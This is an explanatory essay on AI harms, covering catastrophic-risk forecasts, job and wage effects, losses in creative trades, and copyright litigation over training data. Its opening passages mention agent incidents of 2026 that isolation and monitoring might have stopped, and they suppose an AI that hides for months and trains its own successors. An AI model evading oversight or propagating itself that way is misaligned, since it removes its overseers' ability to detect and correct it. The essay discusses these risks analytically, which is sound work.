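People who deny that AI is a nuclear-scale threat can mean three different things. One is that the harm is too small, which is true of everything that has happened so far. Even the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, which he thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, would be a far smaller disaster than a nuclear war. But if they also mean that AI could never eventually do nuclear-scale harm, they have to rule out an engineered pandemic and an AI-assisted nuclear launch, neither of which requires superintelligence.

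Others think the danger is real but too far off. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people worried about AI gave a median estimate of about a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics gave about 0.1%. The two groups' estimates for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A distant danger is a good reason to put off expensive measures such as pacing, provided progress is slow enough to leave time for them later.

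A low probability is harder to use as a reason for doing nothing. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% means an expected loss of more than 30 million lives, which exceeds the 27 million direct deaths in the modelled war between India and Pakistan. An opponent of safety rules has to argue that the true probability is lower still, or that the rules would not reduce it. The second argument works better against some rules than others. Isolating test systems from the internet and monitoring agents as they work would have prevented or shortened the incidents of 2026, but nobody can yet test whether a measure would stop an AI that hides for months and trains its own successors.

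## Jobs, wages and who gets the income

The claim that AI is destroying jobs is easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because governments count jobs every month and companies keep payroll records. By late 2026, records from the United States and France showed that employers were hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work AI does well. None of the countries studied had lost jobs on a large scale. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

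### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounting assistant, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the figures to a manager. Software may take over the invoices and leave the rest. In their model, automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers workers' share of income. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. It also creates new tasks, such as checking an AI's work.

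The balance of these effects decides what happens to workers' total pay:

total pay = output × labour's share of income

In the simplest version, labour's share of income is the share of tasks that people do, weighted by value. Suppose AI takes over enough tasks to cut people's share from 80% to 70%. Output would have to rise by 14% to keep total pay the same (80/70 = 1.14). If AI does the tasks it takes over 30% more cheaply, output rises by only about 3%, because the saving applies to a tenth of all tasks, and total pay falls by about 10%. But if newly created tasks for people bring their share back up to 78%, total pay is slightly higher than before.

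In the model, mediocre automation can be worse for workers than brilliant automation. A machine that is barely cheaper than a person still replaces the person at that task, but raises output too little to create much demand for other work. In the past, new tasks have offset a great deal of automation. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The model doesn't guarantee that new tasks will keep appearing fast enough, or that AI won't do those too.

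A fall in total pay can mean fewer jobs, lower wages or both. Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the result depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over the simple parts of a job, employers may need fewer people but pay them more for their expertise. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and wages may fall, as when satellite navigation let other drivers compete with London cabbies who had spent years memorising the streets.

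### Acemoglu's 0.66% and newer estimates

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to forecast how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years:

1. Earlier research suggested that AI could do or speed up about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their share of pay.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Experiments suggested that AI would save about 27% of labour costs on a task. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving would be about 14.4%.
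4. The gain in productivity is therefore 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The multiplication is still sound, but AI agents have made its inputs outdated. The 27% is the average result of two experiments with early chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support, in which a person remained in charge of every task. An agent can now do many such tasks from start to finish. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image, and depends on the assumption that a company would often have to pay for its own system. A company can now give a general-purpose model a new task by describing it in plain English. The list of tasks dates from 2023, so it leaves out work that only later models can do.

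If companies used AI for all of the original 19.9% and saved half the labour cost, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.535 = 5.3%, eight times Acemoglu's figure. This illustrates how sensitive the result is to those two assumptions, and the calculation still uses the old list of tasks.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published inputs into the same formula later in 2024 and got 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that its models could add 1.8 points a year to American labour productivity (output per hour of work), a slightly different measure. It cut that to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in January 2026, after allowing for tasks on which Claude fails. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and it relied partly on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take people. All these projections predate the agents of late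 2026.

### A 19% gap among young Americans

Productivity forecasts don't measure whether employers are hiring young workers. The best-known evidence on that comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

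After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

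This gap appeared because employers hired fewer beginners. Young people already in exposed jobs did not lose or leave them more often than others. Pay hardly changed, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Anthropic's records of how people use Claude provide the strongest hint that AI is responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude with those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Among workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more joint work. One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained from experience.

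The 19% figure is open to two serious doubts. The first is that exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for education halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. If the pandemic harmed graduates' education, as it may have, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is replacing what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect. The second doubt is that ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms, may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it might have been zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

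### France, Canada and Denmark

Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, describes a similar pattern in France. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. They fell by 42% among young software developers. Hires of all kinds fell by 22.1% in the exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the others, so employers were not just switching to temporary contracts.

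Departures of young people from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). This helps explain why hiring could drop so far without total staff shrinking. Of about 6,000 firms studied, nearly 600 used AI intensively. These firms had cut hiring of young people more than the others, but their total employment did not differ significantly. French law makes it difficult to dismiss permanent staff, so employers that need fewer people often stop replacing those who leave.

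In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in labour force surveys going back to 2006 that AI had reduced hiring or increased departures. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians can't find work, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs that AI could most easily replace.

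The Bank of Canada found more cause for concern using a different measure, the rate at which unemployed people find work. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports an estimated gap of 13.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed workers in 2025, up from 2.2 in 2015 to 2019. Both results can be right, because employers might hire for exposed jobs at nearly the same rate as before while more unemployed people compete for each opening. Both institutions agree that workers in exposed jobs haven't been losing them more often.

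None of these comparisons shows whether the employers who cut back were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed for adopters and non-adopters after ChatGPT's release, a method called difference-in-differences. After two years, the average effect was close to zero, and they could rule out effects above 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used a chatbot every day.

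Danish employers had also been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut this hiring more than the others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in hiring. However, the data end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used. Comparing workplaces this way would also miss a slowdown that affected both groups, for instance if employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

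An American study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, based on the online CVs of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, found the opposite. According to AI World, junior hiring slowed sharply at firms that adopted AI, while their senior employment kept growing. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum identified adopters by their job advertisements for people to integrate AI, which probably picks out more ambitious firms than the Danish survey does. But the slowdown began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around it that quickly, so something else may have started the slowdown.

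### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Borrowing became more expensive, and companies that had been expanding stopped. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think there is a more plausible explanation for the data than AI, and they suggested interest rates to Brynjolfsson and colleagues as one possibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the American gap was almost unchanged. That answer is good but incomplete, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, while the jobs exposed to AI are in offices.

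Technology companies had also hired far too many people during the pandemic. In Statistics Canada's figures, hiring in coding jobs was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2026, so the fall since 2022 may partly reflect the end of that boom rather than AI. In the American data, the gap remains when technology firms or computing jobs are excluded. The most exposed jobs did boom during the pandemic, which is consistent with over-hiring, and by November 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs. But they then kept falling for more than three years, which over-hiring alone does not explain.

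The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI. Managers may prefer not to train beginners they rarely meet, and most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Adjusting for remote work reduces the American gap from 18 points to 15, but other researchers using online CVs found a much larger reduction. The French researchers add that remote work led companies to write down their procedures, which made the tasks easier to automate. They also say that companies with more remote work later adopted AI faster. If they are right, some of the apparent effect of remote work is an early stage of automation.

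The French study names all three causes but can't separate their effects from AI's, partly because it measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after hiring began to fall. The Danish method separates them better, since a rise in interest rates should affect similar workplaces in much the same way whether or not they use chatbots.

Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis of why unemployment rose among Americans aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and late 2025. They attributed 2.9 percentage points to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills. On those figures, AI accounts for at most about a quarter of the combined rise, unless it also contributed to the shortage of openings.

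### Which workers gain and which lose

Earlier waves of automation mostly affected factory workers, and many economists expected AI to affect well-paid professionals instead. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* reports a projection by the Economic and Social Research Institute that middle- and higher-income households in Ireland could be particularly exposed.

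French data suggest that lower-paid office workers are more at risk from AI. Economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France rated how well AI could perform 16,740 skills, then lowered the rating for work that needs experience or human contact. According to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, clerical staff in company administration scored 96 out of 100 for exposure to AI and earned an average of €13.10 an hour after deductions. Managers in the same field scored 73 and earned €29.70. Women hold 63% of the most exposed jobs but about half of all jobs. So far, hiring in the most exposed jobs has fallen equally for young women and young men.

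Access to the technology is also unequal. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that 37% of workers with a degree had used generative AI in the previous year, compared with 7% of those with no more than a high school education. Part of that difference must come from the kinds of jobs they do, since a bricklayer has less use for a chatbot than a lawyer does.

Within a single occupation, AI can narrow the gap between the best workers and the rest. *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (2024), a review from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that the least experienced or least skilled workers consistently gained the most. In the best-known case, a company gave an AI assistant to some of its more than 5,000 customer support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The novices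 and weakest agents resolved 34% more, while the best agents barely improved. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it could suggest to a beginner what an expert would have said.

AI may also help people change occupation. Danes who used chatbots were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Humlum and Vestergaard warn that these movers were too few to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

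These gains reach only people who have a job. An AI assistant that lets a novice perform like a veteran reduces inequality among the staff, but if the employer then needs fewer novices, it increases inequality between people who were hired and people who weren't. A company that stops training beginners may also run short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI is doing their work by then.

### Wages or profits

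When AI does a task that a person used to do, the payment goes to the owners of the software, the chips and the company using them. This is how AI could increase inequality most, because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households.

The share of American business income that goes to workers fell from above 60% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, and nobody has yet isolated AI's part in the rest. In his 2024 paper, Acemoglu projected that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, though he expected only a small gain in productivity.

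In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, companies expected AI to raise their productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais 2026). They didn't expect to cut their prices significantly. If their costs fall and their prices don't, the difference will go to profits unless employees can bargain for some of it. Competition might later force prices down, which would benefit customers.

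In the most extreme scenarios, AI can do every task. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this in 2024 and found that wages could rise for years, as automation made the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse as the economy approached full automation. Total output would be enormous, but people who owned nothing would depend on governments or charity for a share of it. Rising wages today would therefore be poor evidence that wages are safe. The collapse would happen only if AI and robots could replace people in nearly all work, including work where customers might prefer a person.

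### Large firms and rich countries

Large companies have adopted AI faster than small ones. Genre and Parpais found that 83% of French firms with at least 1,000 employees used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 64% of those with 20 to 49. The gap was much wider in Ireland in 2025, where 57.3% of large firms and 16.8% of small ones used AI. A group that advises the Irish government on skills warned of a "two-speed economy" in which large firms take most of the gains.

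But firms that use AI do not necessarily profit from it. Only 31% of the French firms that used it had already seen higher productivity. Small firms can rent the same models as large ones without building a data centre, so they may catch up more easily than they did with earlier technologies that required expensive machinery. The companies that sell the models and chips have fewer competitors, and could get a large part of the gains whichever customers do best.

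Much less is known about how AI will affect inequality between countries. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in the poorest. The lower share means that fewer workers in poor countries can become more productive with AI, even if it also protects some jobs. A 2025 IMF simulation projected that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones.

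Anthropic's figures from September 2025 show that use of Claude was already uneven across countries. Relative to its working-age population, Israel used Claude about seven times as much as the world average, and Nigeria about a fifth as much. These figures cover one American product, so they are a poor guide to AI use in places where people prefer another. Countries such as India and the Philippines are particularly at risk because they earn a lot from call centres and other office work for foreign companies. Although they can use open-weight models free of charge, their clients abroad can use the same models to replace their services.

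### What would count as mass displacement

Mass displacement has no agreed definition. A reasonable threshold would be a rise in national unemployment of at least five percentage points that lasts a year or more, begins in jobs exposed to AI and is not caused by an ordinary recession. Unemployment in the United States rose by that much after the 2008 financial crisis, from 5% to 10%. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That would meet the threshold and leave roughly 17 to 34 million people in the United States out of work.

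Nothing like this had happened by the latest figures:

| Warning sign | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs | Yes in the United States and France, but not clearly in Canada |
| People lose exposed jobs more often | Not in the main studies, though there is tentative evidence for graduates in California |
| Experienced workers fall behind too | Not in American payrolls, and much less than young people in France |
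| Pay falls in exposed jobs | No, but base pay grew a little more slowly for Americans who stayed in them |
| Total employment falls | No. It rose by about 6% in the American payroll data |

The gap among young Americans is serious for the people concerned, but it is too small to show up in national totals or to count as mass displacement. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2% of all employment in the sample (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21).

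The absence of mass displacement so far is weaker evidence about the future. The American data end in June 2026 and the Canadian data in August, so they barely cover the faster progress that Amodei says began that summer. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and companies' use of AI was still modest. The Irish institute's central projection is that AI could displace 7% of existing jobs in the short to medium term.

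A loss of that size would do more harm if it happened quickly. If 2.5% of workers retire each year, an economy could lose 7% of its jobs over ten years without layoffs, because employers could leave some retirees' jobs unfilled, though young people would find it harder to get a first job. If the same jobs disappeared in two years, retirements would cover only five of the seven percentage points, and employers would have to lay people off even if they hired nobody. Slower AI development might therefore protect workers in a way that incident reports and safety audits would not, although companies could still automate a great deal with existing models.

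## Creative work and its pay

Payroll records miss many novelists, illustrators, translators and musicians, because they are often self-employed and earn money per commission or per copy sold. AI affects their incomes in four ways. Developers copy their work to train models, usually without paying. Clients use AI instead of hiring them. Cheap AI output competes with their work for buyers. Some of them also use AI to work faster. A remedy for one effect may do nothing about the others. For example, a licence fee for training doesn't bring back a client who has stopped commissioning pictures.

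### What happens to one illustrator

Suppose an illustrator draws ten magazine pictures a month at £400 each and earns £4,000.

1. A developer copies her online portfolio to train an image model. Her income doesn't fall yet, but she gets nothing for a use that is worth money to the developer.
2. Some art editors start generating pictures themselves. If she loses three commissions a month, her income falls to £2,800.
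3. She tries to make up the loss by selling prints online. Buyers there scroll past thousands of AI pictures, so she sells fewer prints than she would have a few years ago.
4. She starts using AI for rough sketches and finishes each picture in half the time. She could now draw 20 a month, but she has clients for only seven. The tool raises her income only if faster work or lower prices attract new clients.

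Google began putting AI summaries above its search results in 2024, and news publishers also lose advertising revenue when readers don't click through to their articles, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

Freelancers in Bangladesh described much the same problem in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Of the 30 participants, 21 used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks or jobs, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days, but AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most.

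### What creators say they have lost

Most figures on creative incomes come from surveys that ask people whether AI has cost them work:

| Trade | Date and sample | Self-reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Novelists, UK | 2025, 258 novelists | 39% say AI has already reduced their income |
| Illustrators, UK | 2026, Association of Illustrators survey | 46% have lost work to AI |
| Photographers, UK | Published January 2026, about 600 people | 58% have lost work to AI |
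| Literary translators, Europe | January 2026, 1,785 people | About 30% report fewer jobs or worse-paid ones |
| Manga artists, illustrators and others, Japan | October 2025, 24,991 responses | About 12% lost income in the past year |

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that the novelists' losses include other work that supports their writing. A novelist who pays the rent by writing advertising copy can therefore lose money to AI even if nobody reads AI novels. The researchers also surveyed 74 people in the book industry, according to The Bookseller. The survey's most quoted results are predictions: 51% of novelists think AI will probably replace their work entirely, and 85% expect to earn less.

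新京报's *AI冲击插画行业* (2026) reports that the illustrators' figure has risen from about a third in 2025. But people who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, and an illustrator often can't tell whether a client who stopped calling switched to AI or ran out of money.

Losing work is also different from losing income. The photographers in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reported a 10% rise in income over the year. The article also puts their losses at £34,900 per person and £1,012 million in total. That total would require about 29,000 photographers to have lost money, but the association that ran the survey has about 3,000 members.

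AI can also make the remaining work worse. *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer* (Solym, 2026) reports that about a third of the translators surveyed had been offered work correcting machine translations, and that two-thirds of those said they had turned it down. The translators' federation says this work generally comes with shorter deadlines and lower rates. In Japan, creators who lost income said clients cut their fees and often required them to use AI, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

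The evidence for musicians is thinner. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) summarises a report by five British creators' groups in which musicians said their incomes had dropped by half. According to The Stage, the report pools surveys that trade bodies ran between 2023 and 2025. The best-known figure for music is a December 2024 forecast by CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, which projected that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The forecast depends on assumptions about how much AI music people will listen to, so it isn't evidence that musicians have already lost income.

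### What job postings and book sales show

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used records from Upwork, a large hiring site, rather than people's recollections to compare freelancers before and after the release of ChatGPT and the first popular image generators. Freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI got 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less than those in less exposed ones. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their Brookings summary of the study, reports that the best-rated freelancers lost the most, perhaps because AI let weaker competitors produce similar work. The data cover only the first six to eight months after each release.

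Another study found larger falls in the number of jobs clients posted. Posts for writers fell by 30%, and those for graphic designers and 3D modellers by 17%, relative to posts for jobs that AI can't easily do, according to The Decoder. But *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such research, describes a study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT's release, while translators completed fewer and earned less.

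*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has the newest platform figures. Blog posts, product descriptions and similar writing made up 1.84% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 and 1.27% a year later, a fall of almost a third. Video and animation rose from 8.6% to 10%. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both prefer to show that work is changing rather than disappearing, but their figures still suggest that clients are quickly buying less simple text. The figures are based on job posts and don't measure what freelancers earn.

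The best evidence that AI output crowds out other work comes from books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 fiction books, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. In a fifth of the books, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026.

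In the same sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. That comparison probably exaggerates the crowding, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. It starts almost empty and then accumulates titles whose sales may have faded as they aged.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, using each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On that measure, books with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, the last genre AI reached, where such books earned 35% more. Crowding by AI books would explain that pattern, while a general slump in book sales would not. However, earnings per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and genres differ in many other ways, so the study can't prove that AI caused the fall.

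National figures for the United States are harder to interpret. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries in four years, without a general recession. He thinks AI's share is extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies hide their use of it. Many of those workers lost their jobs because the boom in streaming television ended. Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields* describes a study that found no large difference in earnings between more and less exposed artistic occupations up to 2024. The study's data end before the falls in writing posts that Chin and colleagues measured.

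AI has therefore probably cut earnings from routine commissioned writing and translation, and from simple images. It is much less certain that AI has cut the earnings of creative workers as a whole.

### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses a book for a new purpose, in this case to learn patterns of language.

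Two judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025, for different reasons. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train Claude on books, including print copies it had bought and scanned, but that it had no legal excuse for downloading millions of books from pirate sites. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would flood the market for their work. He added that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

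Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some 350 authors opted out, many hoping to win more on their own, and the lawyers get $101.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). That leaves about $2,900 per book, so an author who splits the money evenly with a publisher gets about $1,450. The payment is for past piracy and doesn't license future training or settle claims over what Claude writes.

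The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court also counted against ROSS the harm to a developing market for licensing such summaries as training data. That reasoning could help authors in other cases. But ROSS's tool only found passages in existing judgments. The court expressly left open whether training a model that writes new text is fair use, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

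The most important undecided case is the one The New York Times and other publishers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court in October that companies already buy and sell licences for AI training. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* that a judge in California appeared open to Anthropic's fair-use defence in a case over song lyrics used to train Claude. No American court has settled the fair-use question for generative AI as a whole.

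Other countries have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. European Union law permits it for commercial purposes unless the owner opts out. Japan permits it with no opt-out, as long as it doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The EU exception did not protect OpenAI in November 2025, when a Munich court ruled against the company because its models had memorised song lyrics. A week earlier, London's High Court had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it doesn't store the pictures it was trained on.

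### "The race for AI is effectively over"

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to protect fair use, saying that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It used the race argument against copyright owners much as other companies had used it against safety rules.

The Justice Department took up the argument on 1 September 2026, in the New York case. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department told the judge compulsory licences would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American copyright. The department also called Chhabria's worry about a flooded market "deeply flawed", arguing that new books don't infringe copyright just by belonging to the same genre as the originals. *United States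 files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the main passages.

The department's claim is much weaker than OpenAI's. The Russian news site The Insider reports that the department said paid licensing would slow innovation, but expressly did not call it an existential threat to the American industry. The department also took no position on whether a licensing system would be affordable or practical, though the case for exempting American companies depends largely on those two questions.

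**What Chinese developers may use.** China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to train on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property, and Chinese copyright law has no general exception for text mining. The law therefore doesn't give Chinese developers the unrestricted access that OpenAI described, but they seem to face little enforcement. DeepSeek wrote in a 2024 paper that it had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books too, so piracy has not obviously given China an advantage.

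Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement gives a rough price for licensing books to train AI. It equals 6% of $25 billion, Astral Codex Ten's low forecast for the cost of training GPT-6. The blog's method of converting cost into time puts the delay at 9 to 18 days, a small part of a lead of four to eight months. Real licences might cost less per year. In 2024 HarperCollins offered $5,000 a title, shared equally with the author, for three years of AI training. At that price, the settlement's 482,000 books would cost about $800 million a year, equivalent to a delay of 5 to 10 days.

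If Alsup's ruling stands, developers can avoid most of even this cost by buying the books. At $20 a copy, the 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. Anthropic's experience is also evidence against OpenAI's prediction. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the following July its Fable 5 still ranked above every Chinese model.

A $1.5 billion payment would cripple a company with a $2.5 billion training budget and, by the same conversion, set it back two and a half to five months. This supports the Justice Department's warning that licensing could leave the market to the largest companies. Books are also a small part of what models learn from, and a developer that had to find and bargain with the owner of every web page might never finish. Radio stations avoid a similar problem by paying royalty societies to play huge catalogues of songs, with fees that often depend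 on the station's revenue. A similar licence for AI would cost small developers less and avoid millions of negotiations.

Governments could also apply copyright rules to everyone who sells in their market, as the EU's AI law does. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) cites the law's Recital 106, under which developers offering models in Europe should respect EU copyright rules wherever they did the training. A Chinese company that wanted European customers would face the same duty as an American one, though a regulator would have trouble checking the company's training data.

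The race argument is therefore a weak reason not to pay for books, but a stronger reason not to require separate negotiations with every owner. For many creators, though, payment for training would replace only a little of what they lose. The illustrator who loses three commissions a month is losing £1,200 a month, and a single payment of $1,450 would cover about one month's loss.

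## Are nearer harms more pressing?

Calling one harm "more pressing" than another combines several judgements, and they don't all favour the same harm. Many people consider lost work, inequality and damage to creative trades more pressing than an AI catastrophe. They reason that an illustrator who has lost three commissions a month is already poorer, while a catastrophe may never happen.

The nearer harms are more likely, since some of them have already happened, but a catastrophe would be larger. A danger ten years away may also need work now if the defences take ten years to build. A catastrophe is harder to reverse, too. A government can compensate someone who loses a job, though a translator who leaves the trade at 50 may never return to it. People most often forget to ask whether action would help, but even a terrible danger gives legislators no reason to act if no law would reduce it.

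Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first helps a million workers who are certain to lose their jobs, and spares each of them harm as bad as losing half a year of healthy life. That saves 500,000 years. The second cuts by a tenth the chance, p, of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 100 million people and cost each of them 40 years, or 4 billion years in all. On average it saves

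0.1 × p × 4 billion = 400 million × p

The programmes are equally good when p is 0.125%. If p is 1%, preventing the pandemic saves 4 million years, eight times as many as helping the workers. If p is 0.01%, it saves 40,000 years, less than a tenth as many as helping the workers. The pandemic programme's effectiveness matters just as much as p. If it cut the danger by only a hundredth, p would have to exceed 1.25% for it to save more years than the other programme. Two people who care equally about workers and pandemic victims can therefore choose different programmes, and nobody has good enough evidence about p to prove either of them wrong.

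*Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate a remote danger but a weaker reason to spend heavily on it, because anyone can invent a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary problem.

Some researchers doubt that nearer harms are separate from catastrophic ones. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought it a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". On that view, reducing inequality or misinformation now may also make a later catastrophe less likely.

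### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI does, not on "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* made much the same case that year. The critics think that attention is scarce and that talk of extinction suits AI companies.

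A law professor argued in Undark's *AI Creators Want Us to Believe AI Is an Existential Threat. Why?* (2023) that warning of extinction might suit AI's creators, because warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing a biased or error-prone product. He expected efforts to prevent extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories.

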